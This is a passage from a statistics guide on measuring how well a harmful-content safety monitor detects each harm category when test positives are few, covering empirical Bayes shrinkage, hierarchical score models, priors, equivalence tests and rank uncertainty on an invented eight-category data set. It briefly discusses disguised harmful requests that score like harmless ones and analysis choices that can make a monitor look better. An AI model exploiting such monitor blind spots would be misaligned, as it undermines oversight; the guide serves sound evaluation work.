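The formula assumes that a category's true AUC is unrelated to its number of positives. This is doubtful for harm categories, because a category with few test positives probably also had few training examples, which may make the monitor worse at detecting it. Shrinkage would then move small categories towards a mean set mainly by larger, easier ones, and their shrunken AUCs would be too high.

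*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) is about cases where true values are related to the standard errors of their estimates. The usual normal model cannot represent this relationship because it assumes the same distribution of true values for every category, whatever its standard error.

In the running example, the four small categories have a pooled AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.921 for the four large ones. The standard error of the difference is at least 0.031, so a gap of 0.038 could easily be chance. If the gap is real, the AUC estimate for trafficking should shrink towards 0.884, which would make it about 0.87 instead of 0.894. Eight categories are too few to decide between this target and the common value.

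With more categories, a regression can account for the link. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, let the common value depend on the standard error and other features. A tester could also use the number of training examples, which is closer to the suspected cause. If there are too few categories for a regression, the simplest check is to repeat the analysis with the small categories shrunk towards their own mean and report both results.

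### Estimating τ from eight categories

The weights depend heavily on $\tau$, and eight AUCs are too few to estimate it precisely. We can find a range of plausible values by adding $\tau^2$ to every sampling variance, re-estimating the common mean, recomputing Q, and keeping each $\tau$ for which Q is not extreme. The resulting 95% interval for $\tau$ runs from 0 to about 0.13. If $\tau$ were 0, every category's estimate would be 0.916, while at 0.13 trafficking would remain low at 0.82 and biological harm would be at 0.97. Trafficking becomes the lowest category again once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.045, which is well inside the interval.

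Most of the evidence that the categories differ also comes from trafficking and weapons, the two categories whose weakness is in question. The estimate of $\tau$ falls from 0.028 to 0.021 when trafficking is removed, and to 0.009 when both are removed. These two categories have only 28 of the 350 positives.

Many more categories would help, but $\tau$ could still be quite uncertain. Efron and Morris also estimated the prevalence of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They estimated the between-city variance at 0.0122 but considered values from 0.0040 to 0.0372 possible, so the largest possible $\tau$ was about three times the smallest.

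Policies seldom have 36 harm categories, so a tester should show how the shrunken AUCs change over a range of $\tau$ values. Results from the same categories on earlier monitors could narrow that range if the monitors are similar. A hierarchical model can instead average over the plausible values of $\tau$. This widens the intervals, but they still depend on an assumption about which values are plausible.

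### Coverage on average

Empirical Bayes also gives an interval for each category, which under the normal model is

$$w_i\hat A_i+(1-w_i)\mu\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{w_i}\,s_i$$

For trafficking, this interval runs from 0.84 to 0.94. The largest-variance interval from the eight trafficking positives alone runs from 0.45 to 0.95. The lower limit is 0.39 higher with no new trafficking examples, so all of the added precision comes from assumptions about how similar the categories are.

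Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the true values don't follow a normal distribution, the coverage of such 95% intervals, averaged over the categories, can be as low as 74%. The risk of low coverage is greatest when shrinkage is strong. They propose intervals with the same centre but a larger multiplier, chosen so that average coverage is at least 95% for any distribution with the same variance. For trafficking, the simplest version of their method gives an interval of 0.81 to 0.98. This calculation still treats $\tau$ as known, and the theory assumes many more than eight categories.

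Intervals can have high average coverage because they work well for typical categories, yet almost always miss the true AUC of an unusual one. Suppose again that the true AUC for trafficking is 0.79. The ordinary interval would almost never contain it, and the wider one would contain it only about one time in eight. For a category of the same size whose true AUC is at the common mean, both intervals would almost always contain the true value.

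*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) tested robust intervals on simulated treatment effects in subgroups. The intervals were 15% to 50% shorter than ordinary ones and their average coverage was above 95%, though coverage for particular subgroups may be lower. Fogliato and colleagues also used the robust method. Their intervals were about 20% narrower than intervals computed separately for each group, with average coverage mostly above 90%. They warn against minimising the average error over all groups when only a few are of interest.

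Armstrong and colleagues defend average coverage by arguing that anyone who shrinks the estimates has already put good performance across the whole group ahead of protection for each member. This argument is reasonable for a school district comparing hundreds of teachers, or for a developer who wants a general picture of a monitor. It doesn't suit a claim that the monitor detects trafficking, because accuracy in the other seven categories can't make up for an error in that one.

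Armstrong and colleagues cite a result that a 95% interval that keeps its stated coverage for every category can be at most 15% shorter, in expectation, than the usual interval, whatever information it borrows. Any larger reduction means giving up the guarantee for individual categories. A claim about trafficking alone therefore has to rest on the interval from its own eight positives.

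## Hierarchical models of the monitor's scores

Shrinking a table of AUCs uses only one number per category. The monitor's scores contain more information, because an AUC treats a positive that scores just above the highest negative the same as one that scores far above it. A hierarchical model of the scores uses these distances, and a single fit gives the AUC, the recall at any threshold and an interval for each. But the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution of scores, and the results for small categories depend heavily on that assumption.

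### A normal curve for each category

Suppose some increasing transformation turns the monitor's scores into values $z$ with these distributions:

$$\text{negatives: } z\sim N(0,1)\qquad \text{positives in category } k:\; z\sim N(\delta_k,\sigma^2)\qquad \delta_k\sim N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

Here $\delta_k$ is how far the average positive in category $k$ lies above the average negative, in standard deviations of the negatives. All categories share the spread $\sigma$. The between-category variance $\tau^2$ now measures variation in the $\delta_k$, so its values can't be compared with those on the AUC scale.

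The difference between a random positive and a random negative is normal with mean $\delta_k$ and variance $1+\sigma^2$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

$$\text{AUC}_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta_k}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

A false-alarm rate of $f$ puts the threshold at $c=\Phi^{-1}(1-f)$, and recall there is $\Phi\left((\delta_k-c)/\sigma\right)$.

Medical statisticians call two normal curves of this kind the binormal model. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020), a review, cites earlier work that found it a good approximation to many of the ROC curves seen in practice. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change the AUC, so the scores need only be normal after some such transformation. Wang and Martin (2019), in *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, find the transformation from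 the negatives by applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the share of negatives below a score. A positive's transformed score is then $\Phi^{-1}$ of its placement value. This makes almost any set of negatives normal, so the main remaining assumption is that the same transformation makes the positives normal too.

If that assumption holds, the model gives more precise estimates from few positives. For example, with ten positives, unlimited negatives, an AUC of 0.90 and positive scores twice as spread out as the negative ones, the ordinary AUC estimate has a standard error of 0.068. If $\sigma$ is already known from the larger categories, the estimate from the average transformed score has a standard error of 0.050. The ordinary estimate would need about 19 positives to be that precise.

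### Fitting the model to the eight categories

Suppose that in the invented data set, the logits of the monitor's scores are normally distributed among the negatives, so that subtracting the negatives' mean from a logit and dividing by their standard deviation gives $z$. Suppose also that $\sigma$ is 2 and that each category's average $z$ matches its observed AUC. The five biological positives have an average $z$ of 4.8, and all of them lie above the highest negative, which is at about 3.2.

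The model needs priors, which are distributions for the unknown parameters before seeing the data. The fit below uses a flat prior for $\mu$ and a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 for $\tau$. A half-normal is the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. The fit holds $\sigma$ at 2, although a full analysis would estimate $\sigma$ from all 350 positives.

For a given $\tau$, the fit shrinks each category's average $z$ towards the common mean as before, but with a sampling variance of $\sigma^2/n_k$. When $\tau$ is 0.5, the category's own average gets a weight of $n_k/(n_k+16)$. The fit then averages over all values of $\tau$, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it fits the eight averages. In a larger model, software does this averaging by drawing thousands of plausible sets of parameters. Each draw gives an AUC for each category, and the middle 95% of a category's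 AUCs form its interval.

| Harm category | Positives | Average $z$ | Weight on own scores | AUC (95% interval) | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 3.30 | 0.82 | 0.93 (0.91–0.95) | 0.68 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 3.68 | 0.73 | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 0.73 |
| Harassment | 45 | 2.63 | 0.68 | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.59 |
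| Weapons | 20 | 2.22 | 0.52 | 0.89 (0.80–0.93) | 0.57 |
| Drugs | 12 | 4.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) | 0.73 |
| Trafficking | 8 | 1.80 | 0.33 | 0.89 (0.76–0.94) | 0.58 |
| Biological | 5 | 4.80 | 0.25 | 0.94 (0.88–0.98) | 0.72 |

The intervals for recall are wider than those for the AUC. For biological harm, recall at a 1% false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.89.

### What five perfect scores contribute

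Biological harm has an observed AUC of 1.00, and most methods for a single category fail at that value. This model still works because it uses the scores, whose average $z$ of 4.8 is an ordinary number. Even without the other categories, that average corresponds to an AUC of $\Phi(4.8/\sqrt5)=0.98$.

That figure relies on the logit scale being right far above the highest negative, where there are no negatives to check it. A more cautious analysis uses only the ranks. The data then show only that all five positives exceed 3.2, which has a probability of

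$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta-3.2}{2}\right)^5$$

This probability keeps rising towards 1 as $\delta$ grows, so without a prior the estimate of $\delta$ would be infinite and the estimated AUC would be 1. The prior keeps the estimate finite by making very large values of $\delta$ implausible.

We can see how much the prior contributes by fixing $\tau$ at 0.5 and leaving out the biological examples. The other seven categories then predict an AUC of 0.91 for biological harm, with an interval of 0.81 to 0.97. Adding the ranks of the five biological positives raises the estimate to 0.94 and narrows the interval to 0.88 to 0.98, so most of the estimate comes from the other categories, such as fraud and cyber misuse. The five positives alone, with no assumption about the scores, gave a lower limit of 0.48.

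Wang and Martin describe a method by Gu and Ghosal that fits the two-group model from ranks. The method draws a value of $z$ for every example, keeping each value between those of its neighbours in the ranking. It then draws the mean and spread of the positives given those values, and repeats both steps. The top-ranked positive has no neighbour above it, so only the assumed normal curve limits how high its value can go.

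### Priors for τ with few categories

A prior is easier to judge by the differences it implies between categories. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) gives these differences for the half-normal prior. With a scale of $\phi$, half of all pairs of groups differ by less than $0.52\phi$, and one pair in twenty differs by more than $3.09\phi$. For a monitor, a scale of 0.5 would mean that one pair of categories in twenty differs by at least as much as AUCs of 0.92 and 0.75. With a scale of 1, the second AUC would be 0.50, which seems too pessimistic for categories that share a monitor.

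The next table shows the results of refitting the model with other priors, first to all eight categories and then to a shorter policy covering only fraud, weapons and biological harm.

| Prior | Median τ, eight categories | Median τ, three categories | Weight on biological harm's own scores at that τ, three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
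| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Uniform on τ | 0.72 | 2.2 | 0.85 |
| Inverse gamma on τ², parameters 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Inverse gamma on τ², parameters 0.000001 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

With eight categories, replacing the first prior with the uniform one lowers the AUC for trafficking only from 0.89 to 0.87. With three categories, the result depends largely on the prior. Under the uniform prior, the 95% interval for $\tau$ reaches almost 50, which is absurd because a $\delta$ of 5 already means near-perfect detection.

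The two inverse-gamma priors are meant to be uninformative, but the choice between two tiny constants changes the median $\tau$ from 0.74 to 0.43. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows with an example how badly such priors can behave. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (Röver, Bender and colleagues, 2020) explains that an inverse gamma suits the variance of values that are observed directly, where two unequal values rule out a variance of zero. Category averages, however, can differ through sampling noise alone, so $\tau$ may well be zero, yet the inverse gamma gives zero no probability density.

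Gelman recommends a uniform prior on $\tau$ in general and a half-t prior when there are few groups. The half-t has a longer tail than the half-normal. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) argues for using the half-Cauchy, the longest-tailed of the usual half-t choices, as the default. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors mostly gave less biased estimates of $\tau$ than inverse-gamma priors. Intervals from the two kinds of prior had similar coverage, but the inverse-gamma intervals were shorter.

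Röver and colleagues studied medical meta-analyses with two to five trials, where the posterior for $\tau$ often closely resembled the prior. They regard overestimating $\tau$ as the less harmful error because it keeps the groups more separate. This advice needs care in a safety test, because a larger $\tau$ can make a monitor look better. In the three-category example, it raises the AUC for biological harm from 0.94 to 0.98 by giving more weight to five perfect results. A tester should choose the prior before seeing the scores and also report the estimate under at least one wider and one narrower prior.

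### Related categories, features and several monitors

The basic model treats the categories as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the tester has no reason to expect any particular one to be easier. That is doubtful for two kinds of fraud, which probably resemble each other more than either resembles self-harm. A nested model adds a level for the family:

$$\delta_k\sim N(\eta_{j},\tau_1^2),\qquad \eta_j\sim N(\mu,\tau_2^2)$$

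Here $\eta_j$ is the mean of family $j$, to which category $k$ belongs. Suppose $\tau_1$ is 0.3, $\tau_2$ is 0.4, and plentiful data give the fraud family a mean of 3.3. The estimate for a new kind of fraud with five positives would shrink towards 3.3, with a weight of 0.10 on its own scores. With no families and the same total variance, it would shrink towards 3.1, with a weight of 0.24. The extra level helps only if there are enough families to estimate both variances, and eight categories in three or four families are not enough without informative priors.

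Wolbers and colleagues found a related trade-off in simulated drug trials. Fitting all the subgroups in one model, rather than separate models for sex, region and so on, gave more information about $\tau$ and reduced dependence on the prior. However, the joint model assumes that quite different subgroups are exchangeable, and it had slightly more bias and worse coverage. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a nested model to save compute when testing language models. Its method models repeated responses within questions and questions within a test, and stops collecting data once the interval for the result is narrow enough.

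Category features enter the model by replacing $\mu$ with $\mu+\beta x_k$, where $x_k$ might be the amount of training data. Features of individual examples can matter too. Ghosal (2024), in *Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation*, gives the formula for an AUC that depends on such a feature. If each extra thousand tokens raises the average positive score by $\beta_1$ and the average negative score by $\beta_0$, the AUC at a length of $x$ thousand tokens is

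$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta_k+(\beta_1-\beta_0)x}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

This AUC therefore doesn't change if length raises both averages equally. Length could still lower the AUC of a mixed test set, where long harmless conversations are compared with short harmful ones.

When several monitors score the same examples, a disguised request will probably get a low score from all of them, so treating three monitors' scores for five positives as 15 independent values would overstate the evidence. The model can account for this by giving each example its own term, shared by every monitor. To support a claim about a type of probe, and not only the copies tested, the model also needs a term for differences between monitors. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises a study of doctors who read medical images for resampling the cases but not the doctors, which made its standard errors too small.

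### Model-based metrics

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) introduced this approach in *Model-based metrics* to test machine-learning models on small groups of patients. Their evaluation model predicts a patient's score from the true outcome, demographic group and other features such as blood pressure. They simulate scores from the fitted model and use them to compute the AUC, the false-alarm rate and the share of alarms that are correct. They resample the patients to get intervals. Refitting a large model for every resample would take too long, so they reweight the original parameter draws.

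Miller and colleagues tested the method on ten samples of 5,000 drawn from records of 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It gave more accurate estimates than computing each group's metrics separately, especially for the smallest groups. Its intervals were less reliable than separate bootstrap intervals, which contained the AUC from the full data 95% of the time. Intervals from most of the evaluation models contained it 83% to 89% of the time, and those from the simplest model, which used only demographics and the outcome, contained it 22% of the time or less. They describe this as slight overconfidence, which understates the problem with the simplest model.

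Herlihy and colleagues later used the same hospital data, with a different prediction model, to compare model-based metrics with methods that shrink the metrics themselves. Their structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes all gave substantially more accurate estimates across the six metrics. Model-based metrics had the narrowest intervals, but their coverage was well below the stated level. The coverage of structured regression stayed close to the stated level.

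One likely reason is that structured regression models the AUC directly, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and it can always revert to each group's own estimate. The AUC also showed no detectable variation between groups, so pulling estimates towards a constant did little harm. For a monitor with eight categories, the comparison favours shrinking the AUCs as the main analysis. Modelling the scores is worth the extra assumptions when the tester also needs recall at several thresholds or wants to include features of individual examples.

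### Bayesian methods for few trials

Two papers from November 2026 apply hierarchical models to AI tests with little data. Both estimate success rates rather than AUCs. For a monitor, the closest equivalent to a success rate is recall at a fixed threshold, where each positive is either detected or missed.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predict how often an AI system will succeed on a new benchmark. They take a prior mean $m$ from about 17.7 million public test results and give it the weight of two observations. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimate is

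$$\frac{2m+s}{2+n}$$

They tested this on 79 pairs of system and benchmark, revealing up to 31 outcomes for each. The mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome fell from 0.253 with no outcomes revealed to 0.174 with 31. The public results contributed little, since a prior mean of 0.5 for every system did slightly better on average. Giving the prior the weight of 32 observations did clearly worse.

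The prior has 6% of the weight with 31 outcomes and 29% with five. If the monitor detects all five biological positives, the estimated recall is 0.86 with a prior mean of 0.5 and 0.97 with a prior mean of 0.9. Ergun and colleagues did not test the coverage of their intervals, so their results support using the method only for point estimates.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, estimate how reliably a model solves a task over many attempts. They model the variation in success rates between tasks as a mixture of up to four beta distributions. Their data cover 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 attempts at each task. From five attempts per task, they estimated the chance that 60 attempts would all succeed. They also estimated a summary of the chance of at least one success, which they call "AUC@k", although it is unrelated to the ROC curve. On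 two collections of competition mathematics, the mixture reduced the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one and from 14.8 to 6.6 on the other. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, it reduced the error from 13.7 to 1.4.

The method helped most when predicting results for more attempts than had been observed. Direct estimates were more accurate once there were as many attempts as the metric required. The gain was largest when there were thousands of questions from which to estimate how success rates vary, whereas a monitor's test set may have only eight categories. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, though they contained the 80-attempt value for all 20 models tested.

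### When the scores are not normal

Wang and Martin doubt that the normal model suits machine learning. They trained a classifier on two measurements that had the same averages in both groups but different spreads. Each measurement was normally distributed within each group, but no increasing transformation made the classifier's scores normal in both groups. An activation monitor combines thousands of measurements, so its scores need not be normal either.

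Leaving out a needed transformation can also cause large errors. Ghosal fitted normal curves to untransformed, skewed scores, with 100 examples in each group. When the logarithms of the scores were exactly normal and the true AUC was 0.91, the typical estimate was 0.06 too low. When the scores followed a gamma distribution and the true AUC was 0.92, it was 0.16 too low. These estimates varied little between samples, so their intervals would have been misleadingly narrow. The ordinary AUC was almost unbiased in both settings.

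A transformation cannot remove a second peak among the positives. Suppose 80% of a category's requests are blatant, with $z$ centred on 4, and 20% are disguised and score exactly like negatives. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The next table compares the true values with those from a single normal curve with the same mean and variance.

| Metric | True value | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
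| AUC | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Recall at 10% false alarms | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Recall at 1% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Recall at 0.1% | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The model overstates the AUC and understates recall at strict thresholds, and more data would not correct either error. *Modelling Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves Using Gaussian Mixtures* (2014) notes that patients at different stages of a disease can produce the same two-peaked pattern, and fits a mixture of normal curves instead. The software package *ROCnReg* (2020) offers a version that estimates the number of curves from the data. Both methods need enough positive examples to reveal the peaks.

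Wang and Martin also measured how often 95% intervals from the rank-based normal model contained the true AUC, using 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. They compared this model with their own method, which puts a normal curve directly around the observed AUC and sets its width with a bootstrap.

| Distribution of positives | Normal model, 25 per group | Normal model, 125 per group | Wang and Martin's method, 125 per group |
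|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97% | 86% | 94% |
| Skewed | 95% | 86% | 94% |
| Two-peaked | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Exponential tail | 90% | 80% | 94% |

Coverage fell even when the positive scores were normally distributed, so a wrong assumption about the distribution's shape cannot be the only cause. The paper suggests that the estimate approaches the true value more slowly than the interval narrows. The paper's own method uses a bootstrap, so it still fails when the positives and negatives separate perfectly.

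### Checking the model with few positives

Miller and colleagues check an evaluation model by testing whether it predicts held-out scores better than a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores. If the histogram predicts better, they change the model or go back to the ordinary estimate for that group. In their simulations, this check detected an overly simple model whose AUC estimates were worse than those made without a model. With five positives, though, the smoothed histogram is so rough that even a bad model could pass the check.

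Pooling the categories makes the check stronger. Subtracting each category's estimated mean from its scores and dividing by $\sigma$ gives 350 values that should look like one standard normal sample. If a fifth of the requests in every category were disguised, the pooled values would have an obvious second peak. A tester can also refit the model without fraud or self-harm to see whether one large category determines $\sigma$ for all the others.

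For a single small category, the tester can simulate new samples from the fitted model and look for features of the real sample that the simulated ones lack. Suppose again that one of the eight trafficking requests scores below all 1,000 negatives and the other seven have placement values of 0.903. With $\tau$ at 0.5, the fitted model would produce a request that low in only about 3% of samples of eight, which suggests that the category may contain a separate kind of request. The outlier also distorts the estimate, because it lies very far from the rest on the normal scale. It lowers the average $z$ to 0.74, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.63, although the observed AUC is 0.79.

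No check can detect a kind of request that is missing from the sample, but the tester can assume that some share of requests are disguised and recompute the result. If a fifth of biological requests scored like harmless ones, the AUC would be at most 0.90, however high the five observed scores were.

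## Comparing and ranking categories and monitors

In the invented data set, biological harm has the highest AUC and trafficking the lowest. A reader may want to know whether the monitor's performance varies between categories at all, whether it is worse on weapons than on fraud, or which category it handles worst. Each question needs its own analysis. Finding the worst category takes the most evidence because it means comparing every category with all the others.

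### Whether the categories differ at all

Cochran's Q, used earlier to estimate the between-category variance, also tests whether all the true AUCs are equal. Its p-value of about 0.08 is weak evidence of a difference, and it doesn't show which categories differ.

*Combining and Comparing Area Estimates across Studies or Strata* (McClish, 1992) describes a chi-square test of this kind that needs only the AUCs and their standard errors, so readers can apply it to a published table without seeing the scores. The result depends on how we calculate the standard errors. The p-value of 0.08 comes from calculating them at the pooled AUC. If we calculate them at each category's own AUC instead, we have to drop biological harm, whose standard error is then zero, and the p-value for the other seven categories is about 0.13.

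The test can easily miss a single weak category. If the true AUC were 0.79 for trafficking and about 0.92 for the other seven categories, the test would find a difference significant at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time with the current numbers of positives. This is because only eight of the 350 positives are trafficking examples.

Drug trials have the same problem. Wolbers and colleagues describe a lymphoma trial of 1,202 patients in which the new treatment reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third overall. With the new treatment, the rate appeared to be 17% higher in the low-risk group and about 40% lower in the other two. The test for a difference between the three groups gave a p-value of 0.14. The low-risk group had only 40 events, and nobody had predicted that the treatment would work differently there. Shrinkage changed the estimate for that group from a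 17% increase to a 26% reduction, but the interval still extended to a 54% increase.

### The gap between two categories

Different positives produce the AUCs for fraud and weapons, so their errors are nearly independent and the variances add. A 95% interval for the gap is

$$(\hat A_1-\hat A_2)\pm1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$$

*Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses the same sum of variances to test the difference between two AUCs from independent samples. The 1,000 negatives that the two categories share contribute too little error to matter here.

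The observed gap is 0.93 − 0.84 = 0.09. Its standard error is $\sqrt{0.016^2+0.056^2}$, or about 0.058, nearly all of it from the 20 weapons positives. The interval runs from −0.02 to 0.20, and the p-value is 0.12. If we instead assume that both categories have the pooled AUC, which is reasonable when testing for equality, the standard error is 0.046 and the p-value is 0.05. These two defensible calculations can lead to different verdicts at a conventional cutoff, so the interval, which includes both no gap and a very large one, is more useful than either verdict.

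Using the observed AUCs to compute standard errors gives an absurd result for biological harm. Its five perfect scores produce a standard error of zero, so the monitor would appear significantly better at detecting biological harm than at detecting six of the other seven categories.

Two categories' AUCs can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so readers who compare categories by checking for overlap can miss differences. Suppose two categories have AUCs of 0.94 and 0.86, each with a standard error of 0.025. Their intervals, 0.89 to 0.99 and 0.81 to 0.91, overlap, but the gap of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.035 and a p-value of 0.02. With equal standard errors, the gap must exceed 3.92 standard errors of one category before the intervals stop overlapping, but only 2.77 to be significant at the 5% level. Intervals that don't overlap therefore indicate a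 difference, but overlap doesn't show whether the categories differ.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League tables and their limitations*, use shorter intervals for comparing two estimates. When the standard errors are equal, each interval extends 1.39 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so two intervals do not overlap exactly when the difference between the estimates is significant at the 5% level. When the standard errors are unequal, the 5% error rate holds only on average over the pairs. They also see little reason to compare each institution with the overall average, since two institutions can both be compatible with the average and still differ from each other.

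### Showing that two categories are nearly equal

A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the monitor is equally good at fraud and weapons, because the interval includes a gap of 0.20. Showing near-equality requires an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, such as 0.05, before seeing the data, and then has to reject both the hypothesis that fraud's AUC is higher by at least that much and the hypothesis that it is lower by at least that much. If each hypothesis is tested at the 5% level, both are rejected when the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

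The gap between fraud and cyber misuse, the two largest categories, is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.028. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), but the equivalence test doesn't show that the categories are equivalent either, because the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07. A margin of 0.10 would be wide enough to show equivalence, but a difference that large could matter a lot in practice.

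Biological harm cannot pass the test at a useful margin. Even if the observed AUCs for biological harm and fraud were equal, the 90% interval for their difference, calculated at the pooled AUC, would extend about 0.14 either side of zero.

For a safety claim, only one direction of the gap may matter. To claim that a monitor does not do much worse on weapons than on fraud, the tester only needs the upper limit of the gap to be below the margin. That upper limit is 0.19 here.

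### Picking out the lowest score

Testers seldom choose which categories to compare before seeing the results. They notice the lowest AUC in the table and ask whether it is really low. The calculations above don't account for choosing a category after seeing the results.

Suppose a policy has twelve categories with ten positives each, and the true AUC is 0.90 for all of them. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.065. The lowest of twelve independent normal values lies, on average, 1.63 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest observed AUC averages

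$$0.90-1.63\times0.065=0.79$$

With exponential scores, the lowest category's average score is slightly lower, about 0.78, because the estimates are skewed. A category named in advance would score 0.79 or less about 5% of the time, but at least one of the twelve would do so about 43% of the time. If the tester then collected ten new positives for the lowest-scoring category, its score would average 0.90, and the monitor would seem to have improved.

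Collecting new positives is also the simplest fix. In *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025) search patient data for the subgroups in which a model's performance differs most. They recommend using one part of the data to find the subgroups and another to estimate performance in them, because using the same data for both is likely to bias the estimates for the chosen subgroups. Eight positives in a category are hardly enough to split, so in practice the second part would have to be new examples.

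Small categories also tend to rank at the top or bottom. In the running example, the four smallest categories have the two highest AUCs and the two lowest, a common pattern when much of the variation is noise.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Eight categories make 28 pairs. If all eight had the same true AUC and the same number of positives, at least one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level in about half of all test sets. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) warn users of *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, that its pairwise tests don't correct for the number of comparisons.

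The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 28 pairs needs a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It is never less powerful than Bonferroni, and both keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Other methods gain some power by accounting for how the tests are related, since the same fraud positives are used in seven of the 28 comparisons.

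In the running example, with standard errors computed at the pooled AUC, four pairs have p-values below 0.05 before correction: trafficking and fraud, trafficking and self-harm, trafficking and drugs, and weapons and self-harm. The smallest p-value is 0.026, far above the corrected threshold of 0.0018, so no pair differs significantly after correction. A tester who had decided beforehand to compare only fraud and trafficking would need no correction and could report that pair's p-value of just under 0.05, though it relies on a normal approximation that is rough with eight positives.

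Adu Bonsu applied a correction to a much larger set of comparisons, covering all 158 patient subgroups in the intensive-care study. Nine subgroups had gaps between the two models' AUCs that clearly exceeded a preset minimum, but none met the full criteria for high priority, even before the correction. Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest on the study's index, but this subgroup had too few patients for an adequately powered test. The ranking was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the subgroups' ranks on the index and their ranks by AUC gap across two separate parts of the data.

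Very small subgroups need special caution. In the simulations with 25 patients and no true difference between the models, the procedure still reported a difference in 61% of samples. Correcting for multiple tests can't fix p-values this inaccurate.

### How uncertain the ranks are

Rankings of schools and hospitals, which statisticians have studied closely, raise the same problem. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, ranked 52 British fertility clinics by live births per treatment, adjusted for the mix of patients. The intervals for 18 clinics excluded the national average, so the clinics did differ. Yet Marshall and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter and five in the top quarter.

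King's College Hospital, the clinic in the bottom quarter, had a birth rate of 8.6% from 1,453 treatments. Another clinic had the lowest rate, 4.9%, but from only 147 treatments, so its low rank was much less certain. A third clinic was sixth from the top with a rate of 21.5%, but with only 82 treatments it could not be confidently placed even in the top half. Ranks in the middle of the table were uncertain even with plenty of data. A clinic with 1,315 treatments ranked 25th from the bottom, with an interval from 15th to 36th. Ranks also moved a lot between years, and one clinic fell 22 places after a change in its birth rate that was not statistically significant.

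Marshall and Spiegelhalter calculated these intervals by simulation. They drew a plausible true rate for each of the 52 clinics from a normal distribution around its estimated rate, ranked the clinics by these draws, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of a clinic's simulated ranks form its interval. The estimated probability that a clinic is the worst is the share of repeats in which it ranks last.

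We can calculate these probabilities directly for the eight harm categories. For one column of the next table, we draw the true AUCs from normal distributions centered on the observed AUCs, with standard errors calculated at the pooled AUC. The last two columns use the shrunken estimates, with $\tau$ fixed at 0.028. Average ranks are calculated with the best category ranked 1.

| Harm category | Positives | Observed rank | Chance of being worst, no shrinkage | Chance of being worst, shrunken | Average rank, shrunken |
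|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 | 4 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3.2 |
| Cyber misuse | 80 | 5 | Under 1% | 5% | 4.7 |
| Self-harm | 60 | 3 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 45 | 6 | 3% | 21% | 6.0 |
| Weapons | 20 | 7 | 24% | 33% | 6.3 |
| Drugs | 12 | 2 | Under 1% | 4% | 3.5 |
| Trafficking | 8 | 8 | 71% | 29% | 6.0 |
| Biological | 5 | 1 | 1% | 6% | 3.8 |

Without shrinkage, trafficking is clearly the most likely to be the worst category. That calculation treats every true AUC as equally plausible beforehand, however far it is from the others, so it doesn't adjust the observed 0.79 toward them. With shrinkage, weapons and trafficking are about equally likely to be worst, and harassment is a little less likely. A larger $\tau$ would bring the probabilities closer to those without shrinkage.

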